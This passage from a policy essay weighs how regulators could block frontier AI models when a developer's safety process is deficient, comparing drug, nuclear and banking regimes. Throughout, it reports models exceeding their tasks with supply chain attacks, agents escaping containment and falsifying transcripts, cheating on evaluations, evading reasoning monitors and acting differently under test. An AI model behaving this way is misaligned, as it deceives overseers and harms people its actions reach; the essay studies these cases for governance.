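OpenAI's response suggests that it thought some of its failures were shared across models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, a boundary similar to the FRONTIER Act's rule on derived models. It then went further, pausing reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release and putting its largest planned training run on hold.

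The company later paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed only after cutting off those systems' internet access. The fix changed a control that all the models share, which is consistent with a common cause.

A pause that delays a company's next product is better evidence of what its managers believe than a press statement. However, managers may pause to reassure regulators, or because they don't yet know what went wrong. The pauses therefore support investigating the other models, but they don't show that any of them was dangerous.

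OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, suggests the opposite. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

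OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but kept other models on sale. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which customers were already using. Although OpenAI had built and tested all of these models itself, it evidently regarded the fault as specific to GPT-6.1 Astra.

In the invented example, GPT-6.1 Astra would be one of the flawed models that the developer's process catches. A regulator that had blocked every OpenAI release after July would have gained nothing by blocking GPT-6.1 Astra, and would also have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market. But OpenAI was judging its own products, largely with its own tests. Its decision to keep selling the other models shows that it considered them acceptable, though an outside finding would be stronger evidence that they were.

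### Similar tests, different results

If models from one developer behave very differently in the same test, a problem found in one is weaker evidence of a problem in another. Help Net Security describes one such comparison, in which AISI ran OpenAI's models in a simulation with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI recorded how often each model went beyond its task and completed a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did occasionally, and GPT-6 Astra did in more than a quarter of runs.

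OpenAI's own test put Sol and Astra in the opposite order. The test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, without the usual safeguards, and measured how often a model exceeded its authority (The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*). Socket, a security company, criticises OpenAI for leaving independent findings out of its launch announcement (*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

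AISI also built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can break into a defended system. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: exceeded its authority | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
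| AISI: broke into Zero Energy | No runs | Every completed run |

OpenAI's response to the July attack may explain the reversal. It began training its models against the behaviour behind the attack, and then measured them in a scenario based on that attack. Astra could have learned to avoid repeating that incident but might still attack in a different setting.

The results weaken any simple inference from a deficient process to a dangerous model, because these models came from the same company within months of each other and still performed differently. They also show that a single test can mislead a regulator. OpenAI's result alone would have raised concern about Sol, while AISI's supply chain result alone would have raised concern about Astra.

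AISI's study of cheating found much smaller differences. All five models it tested sometimes broke the rules of a hacking task. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, and 7.8% and 9.1% for two from Anthropic. Both Anthropic models therefore cheated less often than all three OpenAI models, as one would expect if a developer's methods affect everything it trains. Five models are too few to establish this, but AISI also thinks that training techniques substantially affect how often a model cheats.

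Evidence from an older model could understate the risk from a newer one. In Zero Energy, the older model, Sol, never got in, while Astra got in on every run it finished. Even if a developer's containment were equally weak for both, a failure would have much worse consequences with Astra.

### Why tests of one model may be inconclusive

A regulator that has to prove a model dangerous will usually want to test it, but a model may behave differently if it detects the test. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply chain results, and concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. That uncertainty could give a developer grounds to challenge a bad result or a regulator grounds to doubt a good one.

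The record of a test can also mislead. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to try.

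A model that cheats on an evaluation can look more capable than it is, because it may have found the answer without doing the task. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator relying on an inflated score might block a model for an ability it doesn't have.

Tests also can't show how much more capable a new model is when both it and an earlier model get perfect scores. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

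A perfect score is still evidence of the particular model's abilities, and AISI treats GPT-6.2 Astra's result as a minimum measure of them. But AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, the network had no security team to respond to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

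The released model may also differ from the one that AISI tested. OpenAI replied that the institute had used a pre-release version and the released model had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). A developer can tighten such protections while the regulator is preparing its case, or relax them after a test has gone well. Tests with the safeguards off avoid this problem, but they measure what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards, so the regulator would still have to show that the safeguards can be bypassed.

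### Whether process evidence is more reliable

These difficulties make evidence about the process more attractive. A regulator could use a company's logs to establish whether monitors were running during a test, without having to make the model misbehave. The model could not change the finding by detecting that it was being inspected.

But a process can also look better than it is. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that its agents escaped from, and already had a plan for responding to safety incidents. An inspector who visited in early May and read the documents might well have approved. Developers also write many of the rules themselves and can relax them. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a proposal by the advocacy group ARI, claims that the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years.

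Evidence about a developer's process also depends on evidence about its models. To know how many flaws a developer's tests miss, someone has to run better tests. OpenAI applied its monitors to records of what the July agents had done, and learned afterwards that the monitors would have caught them. Without model tests, a regulator may be able to show that a process breaks the rules but not how much that matters.

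Both kinds of evidence have some value, but bad results are generally more informative than good ones. An agent that escapes shows that it can escape from that environment, and a monitor that nobody switched on can't have caught anything. A test that finds no problems, or a well-written safety plan, shows much less.

A serious process failure is therefore a good reason to distrust a developer's assurance that B is safe, but it is rarely enough to show that B is probably dangerous. In the invented example, B has a 1.2% chance of having a missed flaw, six times the chance for a careful developer's model. Process evidence of that strength is too weak if the law requires proof that B is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the legal test is whether B presents an unacceptable risk, 1.2% could be far too high for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic.

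### Companies, models and uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly for looking at the company, because a model's measurable properties are a poor guide to its dangers. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at programming, but OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it. Related models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to work on an answer, and a count of training operations doesn't capture this improvement.

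Training operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. They also ask what should happen if a model covered by the law designs a better architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train another model below the threshold. Each question has several reasonable answers, and companies would have an incentive to choose the answers that kept their models outside the law.

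A law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think researchers do not yet understand these properties, or agree about them, well enough for that. They want regulation to help the government learn about dangers before they become obvious, which requires looking at everything a developer does. They point out that US law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

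The Hugging Face attack supports the argument for regulating companies. The model behind the attack had no customers, so a law limited to products on sale, or to particular uses, might not have applied. A law that covered the company could have required it to run its monitors on internal tests.

The main objection is that dangers differ by model and by use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places Astra at the company's "critical" level for cyber risk, while OpenAI sells Sol for everyday work. The same model also presents different risks when it drafts letters for a law firm than when it searches a power company's network for weaknesses. A restriction on everything the company makes would ignore these differences.

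Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country. He thinks traditional regulation works less well for the worldwide development of more capable systems, partly because compliance is hard to verify. This is a particular problem for process rules, because a regulator that can't tell whether a developer followed its procedures can't use those procedures to judge the developer's models.

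Ball and Ramakrishnan answer part of this objection. They argue that rules about uses can be at least as burdensome as rules about models, because businesses facing high compliance costs may not adopt AI at all. Their approach also allows some rules about models and uses, so a regulator could still treat Astra and Sol differently.

They take no position on the specific requirements, so a legislature that adopted their approach would still have to choose between the one-step and two-step tests. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is actively considering an industry self-regulatory organisation. Such a body could bind every frontier developer to common rules, but its founders would face the same choice about whether breaking a rule was enough to stop a release.

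## A two-step test applied to frontier models

A legislature that wants a two-step test for frontier models has to decide how closely the deficiency must be linked to the model, who must prove the link, and what the developer can do to end the block on approval. Regulators in other industries work under very different rules on all three points.

### How the regimes compare

For the EU AI Act, the table follows the reading that best fits the text, which no court has yet tested.

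| Regime | What triggers action | Link to the product | Who must prove the case | What the regulator blocks | How the block ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk medical devices | Factory breaks the manufacturing rules | Substantial likelihood of a potential serious risk to health | FDA | Clearance of the device | Company corrects the violation |
| High-risk medical devices | Factory breaks the manufacturing rules | Violation concerns that device | Company | Approval of the device | Company corrects the violation |
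| New drugs | Inadequate manufacturing | Failure concerns that drug | Company | Approval of the drug | Company fixes the problem and applies again |
| Drug applications after fraud | Pattern of untrue statements | Doubt about the data in the application | FDA, then the company | Review of affected applications | FDA finds the data reliable |
| Meat | Insanitary conditions in the plant | Conditions may have made the meat harmful | Department of Agriculture | Sale of the plant's meat | Plant corrects the conditions |
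| Byron reactor, 1984 | Doubt about the contractors' inspectors | Doubt about the reactor's integrity | Utility | Operating licence | Utility shows that the inspectors were competent |
| Boeing 737, 2024 | Poor quality control | None | Boeing, to get the limit lifted | Faster production | FAA accepts that the factory has improved |
| Citigroup, 2014 | Poor capital planning | None | Federal Reserve | Higher payouts | Federal Reserve accepts a new plan |
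| Wells Fargo, 2018 | Weak risk management | None | Nobody, because the bank consented | Growth in assets | Federal Reserve accepts the bank's reforms |
| EU AI Act, withdrawal | Breach of the provider's duties | Withdrawal must be necessary and proportionate | Commission | The model | Article 93 sets no procedure |
| US order of June 2026 | Reported danger in named models | "Unacceptable risk" | Commerce Department, which published no evidence | Access by foreign nationals | Commerce lifts the licence requirement |
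| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Risk comes from what the developer does with the model | Commerce secretary | The model and its derivatives | Order expires, or the developer meets its conditions |
| Anthropic's June option | Missing reports or a poor evaluation | None | Agency | The developer's next models | Developer corrects the violation |

The regulators of Boeing, Citigroup and Wells Fargo did not have to link the deficiency to a product, but they also did not take a product off the market. Anthropic's option is unusual because it requires no such link and would still stop a developer from releasing its next model to customers.

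The last column may matter to a developer as much as the strength of the link. A drug company has to repair its process, whereas Commonwealth Edison could get its licence by rechecking work it had already done. An AI developer might need six months to rebuild its testing programme, while a competent outsider might be able to test one model in six weeks.

### An illustrative test

The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

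1. The regulator must show a material deficiency in a named part of the developer's safety process: capability testing, safeguards, security, containment, incident response or outside evaluation. A deficiency is material if it could cause the developer to miss a serious danger or fail to control one.
2. The regulator must also link the deficiency to the model under review, by whichever of these standards the legislature has chosen:
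   - **Reasonably related:** the developer relied on the deficient part of its process to build, test or protect this model.
   - **Substantial likelihood of serious harm:** because of the deficiency, there is a substantial likelihood that this model, with its planned safeguards, will cause serious harm.
   - **Imminent catastrophic risk:** because of the deficiency, this model presents a present or impending risk of harm on the scale set out in the FRONTIER Act.

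The block would end when the developer had corrected the deficiency.

A deficiency must be "material", so a missing signature would not count. The regulator must also name the part of the process that failed, rather than rely on a general impression that a company is careless. The middle standard is stricter than the one for lower-risk medical devices because it leaves out the word "potentially".

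Developers have more reason to behave well if a regulator needs to show only a weak link between a developer's deficient safety processes and the risk of a particular model. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, writes that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug (Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). AI developers replace their products much faster. If a regulator needed strong evidence about model B before it could withhold approval, a developer that had rushed the evaluation of model A might lose nothing.

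### A presumption that the developer can rebut

In a variant of the test, the regulator has to prove only a material deficiency in the developer's safety process. The law then presumes that the deficiency makes the model too dangerous to release, and the developer can rebut the presumption with a safety case or new outside testing. If the rebuttal succeeds, the developer can release the model before it has finished repairing its process.

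*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

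*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI's guidelines would work. After a team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors must get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

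According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

A dissent report could help a regulator, since it would show where the company's own staff thought the argument was weakest. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The September guidelines also concern training, while the regulator would usually be deciding about a release. A safety case depends on the evidence behind it, so if the deficiency was in capability testing, a case built on the same tests would prove very little.

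The variant must therefore also require that the rebuttal not rely on the part of the process that failed. A developer with weak containment could still use its own capability tests, but one whose capability tests were weak would need an outsider to run new ones on the version it planned to release, with the time and access that the first tests lacked.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed putting the burden on developers in more cases. Around the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold, even if nobody had found a deficiency. OpenAI said the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI also left open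 how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

### Four scenarios

Suppose a regulator had to apply each version of the test to these invented cases:

- **Restricted evaluator.** Before a minor update, a developer gives its outside evaluator two days and no access to the safeguards.
- **Shared containment failure.** All of a developer's agents run behind the same faulty network controls, and several have reached the open internet.
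- **Dangerous model, sound process.** A developer tests a model carefully and finds nothing alarming. Researchers at another company then find that it can help someone make a pathogen.
- **Training on a suspended model.** A regulator has suspended model A because it hid its actions from users. The developer trained model B partly on A's answers and kept no record of which ones.

| Scenario | Reasonably related | Substantial likelihood of serious harm | Imminent catastrophic risk | Presumption with rebuttal |
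|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted evaluator | Block | Release | Release | Block until the developer shows that the update is safe |
| Shared containment failure | Block every agent that relies on the controls | Block only the agents capable of serious harm | Release, unless a catastrophe is close | Block each agent until the developer clears it |
| Dangerous model, sound process | Release | Release | Release | Release |
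| Training on a suspended model | Block | Release, unless evidence connects B to serious harm | Release, unless B itself presents such a risk | Block until the developer shows that B lacks A's fault |

In the first scenario, the evaluator was examining the update that the developer wants to release, so the deficiency is plainly related to the update. But nothing suggests that the update is likely to hurt anyone, so the regulator can't meet either of the stricter standards. Under the presumption, the developer could let the evaluator finish or show that the update changed only a few menus.

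The regulator shouldn't accept a developer's word that an update is minor. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a small revision, yet OpenAI shelved it. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* points out that the model was ready less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. A developer could also split a large change into several small updates if small ones received less scrutiny.

The containment failure is the clearest case of a deficiency that affects many models. Under a "reasonably related" standard, the regulator would block a weak customer service agent along with one that can break into a bank, provided both relied on the faulty controls. A "substantial likelihood" standard would let the regulator distinguish between them, but it would first need to know what each agent could do. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August. It reported that it required its strictest security for work involving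 Astra or cyber models and left many of those tasks paused until it could move them to safer systems, starting with safety research.

The third standard would work badly here. While agents were breaking into a hospital's computers, the regulator might well find an imminent catastrophic risk. Once the developer had shut those agents down, the risk would no longer be imminent, even if the faulty controls were still in place. Under the presumption, the developer could release all its agents by showing convincingly that it had repaired the controls, or release a single agent sooner by showing that it had no network access.

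None of these versions lets the regulator block a dangerous model from a careful developer, because each requires a deficiency first. The regulator should treat a missed danger as proof of poor testing only if the tests fell short of what a competent developer would have done. If every missed danger counted as a deficiency, the first step would be redundant.

Legislators have to deal with this case separately. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. The fifth would allow a block on training or deploying a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The developer need not have done anything wrong. The principle would cover the pathogen model if the limits included help with biological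 weapons. Others want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In the last scenario, the deficiency is the missing record. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, training systems should make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing data or grading answers, so that the company can remove the effects (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). If the developer had kept such records and removed A's answers, the regulator would have no deficiency to rely on. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an order against A would ordinarily extend to B if B had learned in substantial part from A's outputs.

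The presumption is harder to rebut in this case. A model that has learned to hide its actions may also hide them during a test, so the regulator might reasonably ask the developer to retrain B without A's answers. The same problem can arise when two models share weights. According to thezvi, OpenAI hopes to build future models on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If a regulator had suspended GPT-6.1 Astra, permanently banning other models built on that base could waste a sound base model if the fault came from later training. A presumption would let OpenAI prove that the fault was gone.

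Of the four versions, the presumption handles the first, second and fourth scenarios best, because a developer can rebut it to get a harmless model approved, and the regulator doesn't have to gather evidence the developer failed to collect. But it works only if there are enough competent evaluators. If they all have a three-month waiting list, the presumption blocks even a harmless model for three months.

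### What a US court would examine

A developer whose model was denied approval under this test would probably sue. The court would first interpret the statute, then decide whether the regulator's evidence met its requirements. The Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision shows how a regulator can lose on both questions.

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless clearly proven otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. By OSHA's figures, the new limit required about $266 million of investment and would benefit 35,000 workers, or $7,600 per worker before running costs.

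The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) read those words as requiring OSHA to find first that benzene posed a significant health risk in the workplace and that a lower limit was therefore needed. OSHA had treated whether the risk was significant as irrelevant. Stevens called its evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best", and the new limit was struck down.

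Four of the nine justices supported that reading. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance. Lewis Powell, one of the four, thought OSHA had not met its burden of proof, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. Chief Justice Burger, who also joined Stevens, would have left the agency wide discretion to decide which risks were significant once it had properly considered the facts.

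The presumption in the illustrative test resembles the OSHA policy that the Court rejected, since both make a company prove safety. But OSHA had adopted its presumption on its own, under a statute that the Court read as requiring a finding of risk. If Congress wrote a presumption into an AI law, the regulator would have the authority that OSHA lacked. If the law only allowed the regulator to block "unsafe" models, a court could well require it to show a danger in each model it blocked, and the regulator couldn't avoid this by writing a presumption into its own rules.

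A risk can be "significant" without being probable. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Those are chances of harm to an individual, so they don't translate directly into the chance that a model has a flaw. Still, by similar reasoning, a regulator could perhaps call a risk significant even if the model would most likely hurt nobody.

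A later case gives less support to a regulator inferring danger in B from danger in A. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills, which OSHA regulated. But the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the labour secretary had applied the Benzene test and found too little evidence that cottonseed workers faced a significant risk, and that a lower dust limit could substantially reduce it. The experts had unanimously recommended medical checks on the workers, partly to gather better evidence. If an AI law used the same standard, a resemblance between two models might justify more testing but not a block.

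The regulator should therefore record in writing which version of model B the evaluator saw, which tests the evaluator could not run, and why those tests mattered for B. Courts ordinarily judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so better evidence found after a lawsuit began might come too late.

Congress should also specify whether the regulator has to weigh the cost of delay. Powell would have required OSHA to compare costs with benefits, but the following year the Court upheld a limit on cotton dust without requiring that comparison (U.S. Supreme Court's *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards*). If an AI law left this open, the same argument would be likely to arise again.

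### Objections to approval before release

Many critics oppose any system that lets the government hold up a model before release. They mainly object to requiring permission for every model, but several of their arguments also apply to a two-step test.

One concern is that review would delay new models. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that developers often build models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. A two-step test would hold up only developers with a material deficiency. Congress could also set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but a deadline can be too short. The drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster, according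 to *Certified Safe*.

Castro also expects politics to influence approvals. He asks readers to imagine how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might have gone if the government could easily have held up all the company's frontier models. Secrecy makes this danger worse. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models.

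The best reply is that officials can already put pressure on developers without a licensing law. Castro himself warns that they might do so through government contracts. If a statute set out the grounds for withholding approval, a court could check the regulator's decisions against them. Such a statute wouldn't remove favouritism altogether, because an official could still inspect one company every month and its rival every other year. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the same inspection schedule for every large developer.

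Large companies may benefit from regulation that is meant to restrain them. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb compliance costs that would keep a start-up out of the market. He notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

A high threshold would exempt most start-ups but wouldn't help a challenger that had just crossed it. If preparing for outside evaluations cost $20 million a year, that would be 2% of spending for a developer with a budget of $1 billion and 0.2% for one with $10 billion. Government-funded evaluations would narrow this gap. Carpenter also thinks approval is more feasible when there are fewer producers to watch, which puts supervision in conflict with competition.

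The most fundamental criticism is that AI models are too unlike drugs. Carpenter argues that approval works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the molecule, the company and the likely harms. For example, researchers know a lot about how drugs damage the liver and can estimate how likely that damage is. With AI, it may be unclear what counts as the product, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Lyons therefore thinks certifying a model as safe would give people a false sense of security.

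The illustrative test avoids part of this difficulty because the regulator doesn't have to certify that a model is safe. It can find that an evaluator had two days to test a model without predicting every way the model might fail. But unknown dangers are still a problem at the second step, because a developer can't write a complete safety case about harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter suggests treating the invention of scenarios as at least as important as estimating their probabilities. He also suggests that governments could try parts of approval regulation without committing to a full "FDA", since AI policies may be easier to reverse than policies in other areas.

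Castro instead compares models to software, publishing or speech, for which the United States has long rejected government approval in advance. The comparison is more persuasive for a model that writes essays than for an agent that can break into a company's servers. A developer could still make this argument in court, and a law that focused on dangerous actions would be easier to defend than one that let officials object to opinions in a model's output.

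Lyons would rely on reputation and lawsuits instead. He points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public without being ordered to. But that was one developer's decision about one model, and a two-step test is meant for developers that fail to look for dangers or ignore them. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and the damage from a large enough catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay. Carpenter notes that approval and liability coexist in many fields. InfoCom reports that Amodei also wants to combine them, with companies remaining liable even when they follow the new safety rules.

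Castro is probably right that a US law could not stop people from downloading powerful models released abroad. That weakens the case for blocking an American model, but less so the further it is ahead of foreign ones. A block does little to prevent misuse if a foreign model with the same abilities is already free online. But if the American model is a year ahead, a two-month delay could give hospitals and power companies time to repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

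### Narrower restrictions

A regulator could sometimes limit who uses a model, switch off some of its features, or restrict what the developer does with it internally, instead of blocking the whole model. A narrow restriction needs less justification because it burdens the developer and its customers less.

Restricting who can use a model makes sense when it is valuable to trained people but dangerous if available to the public. A regulator might let hospitals and banks use model B to find flaws in their own software while an evaluator finished testing the model. The developer has to be able to check who qualifies, so a list of approved organisations would work better than the nationality rule in the June order.

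A regulator can tailor limits on a model's features to the deficiency. If a developer skipped testing how an agent behaves online, the regulator could allow the model to answer questions but not to browse or run code on outside systems. These limits work only if users can't restore the blocked features by connecting the model to their own software, which is hard to prevent for models with downloadable weights.

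Restrictions on internal use matter because a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the company's "critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom. The longer wait would give an evaluator more time to find a problem before it spread to the next model, but a wait of any length achieves little unless someone runs tests during it.

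Congress could also match the restriction to how closely the deficiency was linked to the model. If the two were reasonably related, the regulator could limit the model's users or features until the developer fixed the problem. It could block a release entirely only if there was a substantial likelihood of serious harm, and it could shut down a model already in use without a prior hearing only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. For model B, the rushed evaluation of A might justify limiting the release to selected customers while a new evaluator carried out a proper evaluation. If that evaluator found that B could break into a power company's network, the regulator would have the evidence to stop the wider release.
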